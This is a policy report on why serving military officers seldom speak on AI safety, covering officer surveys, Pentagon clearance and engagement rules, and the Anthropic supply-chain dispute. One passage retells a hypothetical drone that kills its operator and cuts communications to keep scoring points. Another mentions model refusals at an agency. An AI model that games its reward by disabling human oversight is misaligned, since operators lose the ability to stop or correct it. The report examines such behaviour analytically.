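An official may be worried about AI risk but feel unqualified to say so in front of AI researchers. When the institute asked an open question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many respondents complained about expertise. One cited a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials," and another described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality."

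They connected this to dependence on AI companies. A department that can't test a model has to rely on the seller's account of what it can do, and the seller benefits from impressing the department. Several respondents feared that companies could use this advantage to shape policy for profit. They wanted the government to fund its own research into where AI fails and to build the capacity to test systems before using them for critical military work.

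Respondents disagreed about whether officials underestimate or overestimate AI. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and others also thought the government underestimated how fast AI was improving. But another said leaders overestimated what current systems can do and underestimated how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. One complained that leaders had already concentrated too much on risk.

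These are opinions about colleagues, from people who mostly work on AI and may like to think they understand it better. Nobody tested what senior officials know. The institute used language models to help identify themes in the written answers before its staff read them in full, and it doesn't say how many people raised this complaint.

An older military source suggests the same thing, however. In *Trusting AI*, written for the US Army War College Press, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) argue that the expertise behind the atomic bomb was inside the defence establishment, whereas most AI expertise is in industry and academia. They add that the armed forces can't leave AI to a few specialists, because almost everyone will need some understanding of it. A general could once speak about nuclear weapons with knowledge that outsiders lacked, but outsiders usually know more about frontier AI.

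### Surveys of serving officers

Researchers have surveyed officers, usually at military colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko says the armed forces will draw their generals and admirals from this group.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a fictional war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the AI's purpose, its precision, the amount of human control, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated the AI. Officers rated their trust from one to five after each description, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. Because the features varied at random, he could estimate how much each one affected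 trust by averaging the ratings.

Officers' trust in the AI averaged 0.70 when it had the highest level of precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest, so they leaned towards trusting it even at its least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when a human kept some control or when it was under international regulation. The result on regulation suggests that officers don't simply see outside rules as an obstacle. Lushenko suggests that they may also value international oversight because it helps to spread the blame when something goes wrong.

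*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen) surveyed officers on the Finnish general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Its 134 responses came from 69% of those invited, so its sample is much more representative of its group than the American institute's. The officers rated six statements and could explain their answers. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human supervised it and could step in. Many objected to letting AI give orders to soldiers, particularly where lives were at stake. They would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only after enough testing.

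Both groups want tested systems with people in charge, and other surveys had similar results. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers, whose attitudes depended on largely the same factors as the Americans'. Turunen and Keinonen cite a 2019 study of Australian cadets, who also wanted humans involved in decisions. None of these four studies covers Chinese officers.

"Trust" in Lushenko's experiment means expecting a technology to perform reliably, which is close to the test engineer's idea of safety. The Finnish questions were about military tasks and cyber operations. Neither survey included a question about whether a future AI system might escape everyone's control, so an officer could score high on trust and still fear superintelligence. The American officers also answered in 2023, when AI systems were far weaker.

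The Finnish answers suggest why an officer who sees dangers in AI might not campaign for limits on it. In autumn 2025, opinion shifted markedly on whether to confine AI to routine data collection and monitoring, and most responses favoured using it as widely as possible. The officers argued that restrictions would only give the advantage to an adversary, by which they meant Russia.

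## Who decides whether a serving officer may attend or speak?

In the US armed forces, an officer's superiors decide whether she may attend or speak at an outside event in her official role, and reviewers have for decades checked what officers plan to say in public. In 2025 the Pentagon made approval to attend much stricter and centralized control of its staff's dealings with Congress. Serving officers were missing from the AI safety debate before these changes, and they may still speak as private citizens, so the rules can explain only part of their absence.

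| What the officer wants to do | What the rules require | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Give an official speech on a sensitive subject | Security and policy review of the full text | The Pentagon's review office, once the officer's own organisation has agreed |
| Publish a private article that uses official information on national security | Security review | Usually the officer's own service |
| Attend or speak at an outside event in an official role | Approval of the engagement, under stricter rules since September 2025 | For a Marine colonel, the first general or senior civilian above her |
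| Talk to a member of Congress in an official role | Approval in advance, from one office since October 2025 | The Pentagon's legislative affairs office |
| Join a panel as a private citizen, with no prepared text | No review, but she must still protect secrets | The officer |

### Reviewing the words

The basic rule is in the Department of Defense instruction *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019, last amended in 2022). Reviewers must examine official information before its release if it concerns military matters, national security or anything else of significant concern to the department. "Official information" covers opinions as well as facts, and includes whatever people learned through their jobs, such as a colonel's impressions of an AI model she tested at work.

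The Department of Defense has had a directive titled *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* since at least April 1982, and replaced it with a new version in 1996.

A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014), divides the work into a security review and a policy review. In the first, officials look for classified material, unclassified material that needs protection, and facts that are harmless separately but would reveal a secret in combination. In the second, they check that the text doesn't conflict with the established policies or programmes of the department or the US government.

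These reviews are compulsory when, for example, a general wants to speak in Washington on a sensitive political or military topic, or when the subject may affect foreign relations, cause controversy between agencies or attract national interest. They are also compulsory when the audience would take the speaker for an official spokesperson. A speech by a serving general in favour of a treaty on superintelligence would meet most of these conditions.

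The general's organisation first confirms that the speech reflects its policy position. It then sends the final text to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review at least five working days before the event, or earlier if the speech is complex or controversial. Reviewers can clear the text, suggest changes, require changes or refuse clearance, and the author has 60 days to appeal. Because reviewers don't accept notes or an outline in place of the full text, the process suits a prepared speech much better than a workshop where people debate.

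Policy review is a bigger obstacle than secrecy for an officer who wants to discuss loss of control over AI. Most of that debate concerns published research and commercial models, so secrecy alone would seldom stop an officer from taking part. But an officer who thinks the government is underestimating the danger cannot easily say so in an official speech.

### Speaking as a private citizen

The Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024) recognises that current and former personnel have a constitutional right to express themselves publicly as private citizens. But they must submit written work for review if it contains official information and relates to national security, or if a non-disclosure agreement requires it. The requirement covers blog posts, slides, letters to the editor and novels.

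For private work, reviewers can require authors to remove classified or legally protected information, material covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and anything else that poses a national security risk they can identify and describe. The list does not include disagreement with government policy. Authors must submit an article at least 15 business days before publication, and a book at least 120. An officer who has no opportunity to prepare for an interview or panel doesn't have to submit anything. The memorandum was due to expire in November 2025, but the Department of War's list, *Directive-Type Memorandums*, shows an extension to 8 November 2026.

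Reviewers may require a disclaimer so that private opinions aren't mistaken for official ones. Under the 2019 instruction, private writing must also comply with the department's ethics rules and must not harm the author's work or the department's functions. The condition about harm is vague enough to worry a cautious officer.

Students and teachers at military colleges have some extra protection. The Department of Defense promises to clear their papers for publication if the papers describe official policy accurately, "even if the author takes issue with that policy", as long as they give away no protected information and don't jeopardise the department's interests. A war college is therefore one of the easier places for a serving officer to publish a dissenting argument about AI.

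Retired officers must still submit a memoir for review before publishing it if it draws on official information about national security, but they can sign a one-sentence statement about superintelligence without asking anyone.

### The restrictions of 2025

Rules on outside events also existed before 2025. The Department of Defense Standards of Conduct Office's *Ethics Official Toolbox (Relations with Non-Federal Entities)* lists a 2021 instruction on community outreach and a 2023 memo on supporting events sponsored by outside organizations. But senior officials regularly spoke at such events.

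In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its senior officials from the Aspen Security Forum, citing the "evil of globalism". Days later it suspended participation in think-tank events generally. The chief Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the public affairs office would vet every event to which defence officials were invited (Bertuca, 2025, *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*). The aim was to avoid lending the department's name and credibility to organisations and events that "run counter to the values of this administration". The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, wrote that no official would attend events by "America Last organizations".

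Wilson also gave cost as a reason, promising an end to taxpayer-funded vacations in Aspen. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* pointed out that officials apparently couldn't take part by video either, so cost explains little. Price Floyd, a former head of Pentagon public affairs, told Axios that the department would "shoot themselves in the foot" by reducing the reach of its message, and that companies no longer knew which events to attend. Bertuca called the vetting a significant departure even from the first Trump administration, because these events had let the public hear senior officials and sometimes question them.

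The Takshashila Institution's commentary *The Pentagon's Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance* offers a more sympathetic reading of the suspension. It notes that many leading think tanks take money from foreign governments or defence contractors, which raises credible concerns about bias. It interprets the suspension as an attempt to route influence through the White House, and adds that staying away from public forums reduces the risk that an official will contradict the president. Officials discussing AI faced that risk in 2025, when White House officials were publicly dismissing talk of extinction.

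#### The September memo on outside events

On 15 September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo with an "enhanced framework" for external engagements. Axios' *Scoop* reported his complaint that past engagements had tended to favour certain kinds of institution. The department would now give weight to events with broad audiences, so that its information spread widely and its staff heard a range of perspectives. It could also turn down any host that had not shown "professionalism".

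The memo does not restrict officials to friendly hosts. Hegseth promised to make "a concerted effort" to engage institutions with different views, and to prioritise organisations that behave professionally even when they disagree with the department. Parnell said the procedure streamlined approvals by setting clear principles for them, but Axios considered the wording broad enough for the department to refuse any event that might produce unfavourable news. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a general could cite different parts of the memo to justify either approving or refusing a critical host.

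#### The October memo on Congress

In a memo of 15 October 2025, the Department of War (2025) required personnel to get approval from its legislative affairs office before dealing with Congress or state elected officials in an official capacity. The requirement covers informal views and help with drafting or technical questions. Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, wrote that unauthorised contact, "no matter how well-intentioned", might undermine the department's priorities. They exempted the inspector general's office and left intact whistleblower protections and other legal rights to communicate with Congress.

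Until then, the services, commands and agencies had managed their own relations with Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress*. George Whitesides, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, objected that "Congress decides who Congress will talk to". A congressional aide warned that staff writing defence bills sometimes need information within minutes, and that delays could result in wording that harms the military. Parnell replied that the memo would improve accuracy and responsiveness and did not change how or from whom Congress received information. His last claim seems inconsistent with the memo's requirement for prior approval of all official contact.

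The Associated Press (2025) reported that a second memo, two days later, set up a working group to define the guidance further. For AI safety, the loss probably matters most at the informal stage. A committee can still demand a witness for a hearing, but a test engineer now needs approval before telling a staff member whether a draft clause on testing AI models would work.

### A colonel receives an invitation

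A non-profit invites a Marine colonel who tests autonomous systems to a one-day workshop in Washington on loss of control of AI. Thirty people, most of them AI researchers, will attend under the Chatham House Rule. She doesn't plan to give a talk.

The officer needs approval even if she only attends. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025), message 557/25, applies Hegseth's September memo to the Marines and covers "mere attendance" as well as speaking. The requirement is for people who go in their official capacity, as she would, since the non-profit invited her because of her job.

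She would not have to go through this procedure if the Pentagon hosted the same workshop, or if it were a meeting between her service and the British armed forces. The framework excludes Pentagon-hosted events and military-to-military engagements, along with parades, air shows and some business meetings about contracts. She would still have to follow the memo's general principles and the older outreach rules.

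The officer first sends a written request, in the form of a decision memorandum, up her chain of command. She attaches an analysis of the event that gives its title, date, place and type, the host and its type of institution, and any other participants she knows of. She must state whether journalists will attend, whether anyone will record the event, and whether it is on the record, off the record or under the Chatham House rule.

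The colonel is asking for participants' names to put in a government file, but the Chatham House rule protects their identities, so the organiser may refuse to name them. Her form would then show a largely anonymous gathering, which is unlikely to reassure a general who has never heard of the host.

Next she sets out the benefits under four headings: disclosure and broad audience, accuracy, professionalism, and cost-efficiency. Cost-efficiency is easy to show if she works near Washington, because a day there is cheap. For accuracy, she might argue that researchers misunderstand how the Marines test autonomous systems and that she can correct them. Professionalism depends on the host. If the non-profit has accused the Pentagon of recklessness, she will have to show that it was polite about it.

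The principle of reaching a broad audience is the hard one for her to meet. The message doesn't forbid closed meetings, and the form has a place for the Chatham House rule. But Hegseth wants a broad audience, and thirty people who may not attribute what they hear are nearly the opposite, so a small closed workshop probably starts at a disadvantage. Her best reply is that the same principle includes hearing a wide range of perspectives, and that at the workshop she will meet people she would never meet at a naval conference.

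If the rules require a legal and ethics review, she also attaches one from a military lawyer or the counsel's office. If the non-profit offers her lunch, travel or free admission, she must also consult an ethics official.

An officer's request goes to the first general, admiral or member of the Senior Executive Service (the top grade of career civilian managers) above her. Under Hegseth's memo, this reviewer must be selective in approving requests. A reviewer who thinks a request needs more thought can pass it up to the next level, and it can keep rising from there. The most sensitive cases end up with the Navy secretary's public affairs staff. The U.S. Marine Corps message sets no deadline for a decision.

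A general invited to the same workshop would need a more senior approver. For three- and four-star generals, that is the director of the Marine Corps Staff.

If the organisers later ask the colonel to give a short talk, she must also consider security review. The rules may not require it, because the department defines public release as making information available without restricting access, and a closed workshop restricts access. A careful officer would probably submit her text anyway.

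She could instead take a day's leave and go as a private citizen, since the Marine Corps message covers only official participation. The researchers would still learn from her general experience. But she couldn't speak for the Marines or reveal protected information, and she would have to consider how a public mistake might affect her career.

### What changed in 2026

The framework continued into 2026 with adjustments. The U.S. Navy lists a message of 15 December 2025 that modified its version of the September memo. Three weeks later, the Navy's *External Engagements Approval for the 38th Annual Surface Navy Association* (2026) announced that the Navy secretary had approved the association's national symposium for everyone in the department, including speakers and panel members. It told people going to the symposium not to submit individual requests.

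The secretary made that decision on 8 January, five days before the symposium opened. One decision can clear thousands of people to attend a familiar naval conference, but a colonel who wants to meet thirty AI researchers at a workshop must make her own case. An AI safety organisation could ask for a similar approval, but a Navy secretary is much less likely to spend time on such a small event.

The same approach continued for other large events. A U.S. Navy (2026) message about the Sea-Air-Space exposition in April cited a March letter on approval for external engagements. The Military Officers Association of America's *Conference Attendee Guidance* reported that the Departments of the Navy and the Air Force had approved participation in its February 2027 conference, while the Army's decision was pending. Service members still needed individual approval from their superiors.

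A Navy communication strategy tightened control over messaging further in June 2026. It requires all communication across the fleet to align with a single narrative that fits White House and Pentagon priorities, though local commanders keep some flexibility in how they carry this out (Department of the Navy, 2026). The strategy is aimed mainly at commanders and public affairs staff, but a general who is unsure about an unusual invitation now has another reason to decline it.

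Most of this evidence comes from the Navy and Marine Corps, and the Army or Air Force may have relaxed or tightened their own procedures.

### The British rules

British officers and officials also need permission to speak publicly about their work. Under guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants who give evidence to a parliamentary committee do so on behalf of ministers and under their direction. They can explain the government's policy on AI but are not there to criticise it, much like an American officer after policy review.

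The comparison between the two countries is less clear on attendance. The American rules of 2025 are unusual in requiring a written analysis before an officer may sit in an audience, and it is uncertain whether the Ministry of Defence requires anything similar. A British colonel may therefore be freer than her American counterpart to accept the workshop invitation, but the published rules on giving evidence don't settle that.

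### How much the rules explain

No serving officer appeared among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. The 2025 restrictions can't explain this, because they came two years later. They also couldn't have affected British officers, who were absent too.

Under the older rules, a serving general could hardly have signed that statement in an official role, because his signature would have looked like a new American policy on AI. He could have signed privately, and probably without a security review, since the one-sentence text contained no official information. But the organisers listed people by job title, and the title that made a general's name valuable to the campaign would also have made his private opinion look official.

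Under the same review system, senior officers spoke at think-tank events for years about weapons, budgets and China, so review alone probably doesn't explain their absence from AI safety discussions. Civilian officials also need clearance, and some of them still take part in the AI debate.

If the need for approval were the main obstacle, many officers would probably have joined the debate after retiring, yet only a few have. Some may be out of touch with current AI, but the small number suggests that many officers have no strong wish to take part, or have reasons for caution that remain after they leave the service.

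The 2025 rules probably had their largest effect on officers who would have attended without speaking. A busy colonel might ignore an invitation just to avoid the paperwork, and confusion about the rules may deter people they don't cover. Organisers of AI safety events should therefore be careful about how they interpret an officer's absence. Before 2025, an officer who declined an invitation was probably busy or uninterested. Now she may have wanted to come but been unable to convince a general that an audience of thirty was broad enough.

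## What do officers and their departments gain or lose by speaking?

An officer who speaks publicly about the dangers of AI may embarrass her service if the talk goes badly, and she gains little if it goes well. Her department wants to keep its freedom to use AI, avoid admissions that would help rivals or critics, and follow a president determined to beat China. A former official has described colleagues' fear of taking a position before the president does, and the Pentagon has defended in court its freedom to use AI. The other motives are mostly inferences from how departments behave.

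### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on the future of military air and space technology. According to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, he seemed to describe a simulation in which an AI drone was assigned to destroy missile sites. When a human operator started to interfere, the drone killed the operator and cut the communications system.

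AI safety researchers would recognise the problem as a flawed scoring system. Suppose that designers give a drone points for each missile site it destroys and let a human operator call off strikes. The drone loses potential points whenever a strike is cancelled, so it scores higher if the operator can't cancel any. It could ensure this by killing the operator or by cutting the link that carries the operator's orders.

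Many people, including reporters, believed that the Air Force had run this simulation, but the Air Force denied it. Hamilton said he had described a thought experiment, but he didn't take back the warning and called the drone's behaviour a "plausible outcome".

This affair shows that a remark to a specialist audience can become news in a distorted form, and Hamilton's job title probably made the distorted version more believable. It can't show that other officers avoided speaking about AI safety as a result. Evidence of that would be officers who turned down invitations with Hamilton in mind, or a fall in such talks after June 2023 that had no other cause. An officer who followed the affair could also have learned only to make clear at the start that a story is invented.

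Hamilton and his service had more to lose than to gain from his remarks. If everyone had understood him, some specialists would have had a memorable example. Instead, many people misunderstood him, so his service had to issue a denial and he had to correct himself in public.

### What superiors reward

Officers also learn what to say from what their superiors praise and complain about. In a January 2026 speech on AI at SpaceX's headquarters, Hegseth said, "Speed wins; speed dominates," according to the U.S. Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He told the Pentagon's AI office to define measures of "AI deployment velocity" within 30 days and then report at least monthly. He promised a "wartime approach to people and policies" that block progress, and listed testing and evaluation among the barriers, along with contracting and data sharing.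 A new "barrier removal SWAT team" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

A major who tests targeting software might find that it mistakes school buses for troop carriers in snow. She can report this up her chain of command, where people may welcome it. If she tells a public conference, her superiors may decide that she is one of the people slowing things down. Hegseth didn't threaten anyone for speaking in public, so this effect on speech is an inference, but a careful officer could easily draw the same inference.

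The Pentagon also has few people whose job would lead them to discuss AI risk in public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). With so much to oversee, those three staff are unlikely to spend their time at conferences.

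Officers can safely express some caution about AI. A general could, for example, repeat the advice Vice President JD Vance gave graduating Air Force cadets in May 2026, when he warned them not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Officers take a bigger risk if they suggest that the country should develop AI more slowly.

### The race with China

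In September 2026, senior Pentagon officials publicly rejected the gravest warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

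Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, responded at a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September, saying it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that he thought the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with the government could reduce AI's harms. But market pressure mostly comes after a company's products have hurt somebody, so it would do little to prevent a disaster that nobody survives.

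Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, took the opposite view. According to the Hungarian daily Népszava, citing a Politico report, he said that winning the AI race was probably one of the country's most important tasks, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country must not lose.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the same case on 23 September, hours before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in the United States. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that he accepted that any technology carries risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." He also said that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before its launch.

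Michael, Meink and Stanley are all civilians the administration chose for their posts, so their remarks are good evidence of its policy but not of what officers think.

On the day of Michael's speech, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, adding that his concern was what would happen if the country didn't win. The most direct evidence of how his position affects officials is in Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Former officials told them that some people in the administration see a need to do more about AI safety but don't want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who was associate chief of policy at the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until June 2026, said, "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president." He added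 that technology executives call Trump when they dislike a possible new policy, which may then be changed or dropped.

Garcia didn't work at the Pentagon, but his remark probably applies to defence officials too, because they serve the same president and military culture puts more weight on obedience. But some of them surely agree with Trump. Some respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's anonymous survey leaned towards speed over safety, and nobody had ordered them to. Outsiders can't tell from an official's public statements whether he agrees with the president or is just being loyal.

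#### From winning a race to saying nothing

The AI race with China is a reason for officers to stay silent only if something like these three claims hold. The first is that whoever leads in AI will have a large military advantage. The second is that China won't slow down, so an American slowdown would give it the lead. The third is that American officers strengthen the campaign for a slowdown when they say that AI could escape human control. On this reasoning, officers who have doubts should raise them only internally.

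Trump, Meink and Stanley have publicly supported the first half of that argument. The second half, about what officers should say, is an inference, but it is similar to what the Finnish officers in Turunen and Keinonen's survey thought about restrictions that would help Russia.

The argument is weakest on loss of control. If an American system escapes its operators' control, the United States suffers too, and being ahead may only mean that it happens there first. Stanley's warning about "unilateral disarmament" also doesn't apply to what many of his opponents propose. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause for both countries. Stanley could reply that China might sign and then cheat, and that nobody could be sure of catching it. That is a serious objection, but armed forces have decades of experience in verifying arms agreements, so a general's public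 evidence on verification would be useful to both sides.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has criticised the Pentagon on similar grounds. According to Népszava, he said that a runaway AI that hacks websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. In his view, the department can be very effective at assessing risks but has so far avoided responsibility for this one. The empty posts in its oversight office partly support his criticism. However, the Pentagon may be doing classified work on the problem that he either can't mention or doesn't consider enough.

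### Admissions that help rivals and critics

If a defence ministry announces that its recognition software fails in thick smoke, the enemy will use smoke to defeat it. Legislators may ask why the ministry bought the software, and campaigners may quote the announcement for years. Someone who works for the ministry may therefore prefer to say nothing, even with no scandal to hide.

This motive is plausible but hard to document, because an official who explained exactly what she was avoiding would defeat her purpose. However, officials visibly say little on the record, even about trivial matters. When Hegseth was about to meet Amodei in February 2026, a defence official confirmed the meeting to reporters only on condition of anonymity and disclosed nothing else about it, according to Fortune (2026).

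The Pentagon has also taken some outside advice on technology in private. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of emerging technologies and future military capabilities. Michael oversees its co-leaders, who include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued for public access, and in November a federal judge called the committee's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records but had not ruled on whether it must open the meetings. The secrecy could protect military plans, commercial information or the department's reputation, and the order doesn't establish which.

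The armed forces talk more freely about uses of AI that are harmless to reveal. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has run public competitions for software that finds illegal fishing boats or damaged buildings in satellite images. Undark points out that this work is unclassified, so the military can share it openly.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has clashed with Anthropic, one of the companies most associated with AI safety, over its own freedom to use AI. In the summer of 2025 it announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, whose contract was worth $200 million. By February 2026 Anthropic was the only one of the four with approval for classified networks.

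Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Anthropic's AI to plan missile or bomb strikes. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

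In January 2026 Hegseth directed that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept this. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, written on the day of the deadline, describes how Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, designate the company a "supply chain risk", or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act if it refused. Amodei had already refused, saying in a statement reprinted by Semafor's *Debatable*, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

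Michael argued that the department couldn't rely on a supplier that might object during a war. His example was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used the company's model, Claude, in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

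Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the time, American forces were using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July the Air Force warned many of its biggest contractors that they had until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems. Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September.

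Some officials disagreed in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that federal leaders wanted Anthropic's AI for both warfare and cyber defence, and credited the company with much of an American lead of perhaps 6 to 12 months over China. They didn't put their names to this. It is one of the clearer documented cases of officials having an opinion about AI that they wouldn't express publicly, though they thought the military needed the product, not that it was dangerous.

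#### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
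| Main ruling | Struck down the designation, 27 August | Upheld the designation by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public speech? | Yes | No, the cause was its refusal of a contract term |

The Washington judges did not dispute the Californian court's reading of the narrower law, but they held that the 2018 law covers any risk that a supplier could manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the supplier's intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they deferred to the government's judgement on national security and accepted its fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at an agency.

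Anthropic said it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off. The government eventually dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic had fixed the refusals. The judges still ruled for the government, because Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon will always want the latest one.

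Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by the start of December, so the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

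Michael's position hadn't softened either. "They're definitely supply chain risks," he told CNBC on 20 November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Yet on 1 December Anthropic opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted cyber teams across the American public sector. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organisations in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were.

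### Should a company restrict lawful military use?

The case against company limits is mainly about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, as *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* explains. It also argued that a supplier who can withhold critical technology creates a danger even without meaning to.

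Some people outside Trump's camp accept much of this. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under Joe Biden, wrote in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that Anthropic "overreached" in asking for restrictions beyond the law. She argued that if the company thought the law was inadequate, it should have explained to Congress what AI can do and asked for a better law.

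One argument for the limits is that the law was written before this technology existed and leaves gaps. Neuberger notes that the government may legally analyse data on Americans that it buys from commercial brokers. When people had to read the data themselves, its volume gave some protection. Amodei warned in an essay in January that a powerful AI could look across billions of conversations and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming". Neuberger found it unclear why the Pentagon wanted this option, since finding unknown terrorists at home is normally the FBI's job.

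Of Anthropic's two prohibitions, the one on autonomous weapons is partly a statement about what the product can safely do. Manufacturers routinely make such statements, as when an aircraft maker tells an air force how much weight a wing will bear. The retired general Jack Shanahan agreed with Anthropic about autonomous weapons. However, the aircraft comparison also supports the Pentagon's position, because a commander in an emergency can overload a wing at his own risk but can't override a model's refusal. The prohibition on surveillance is a political judgement, about which engineers have no special authority.

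Even someone who thinks Anthropic was wrong to insist can object to the punishment. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Wildeford thought the Pentagon had a legitimate principle but a terrible strategy. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until 2025, called the designation an abuse of power in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, didn't believe Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product. She expected the next supplier to have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. The two judges in the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break to reviewing every use of Claude by every contractor.

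Either side can cite the race with China. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) pointed out that driving away a leading American company and removing its tools could help China. In October, 17 former national security officials made a similar argument to the appeals court and added that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). One of them, Susan Rice, had also signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

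A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers offered the appeals court a brief supporting Anthropic on 12 March, eight days after the company received formal notice. They may have been more willing to contest a contractor's treatment than to warn of extinction. Serving officers are in a much worse position. If a colonel now says publicly that a language model is unfit for autonomous weapons, she agrees with a company that her own department calls a security risk, and the company's lawyers could quote her against the department. No officer is on record as having kept quiet for this reason, but some have very likely considered it.

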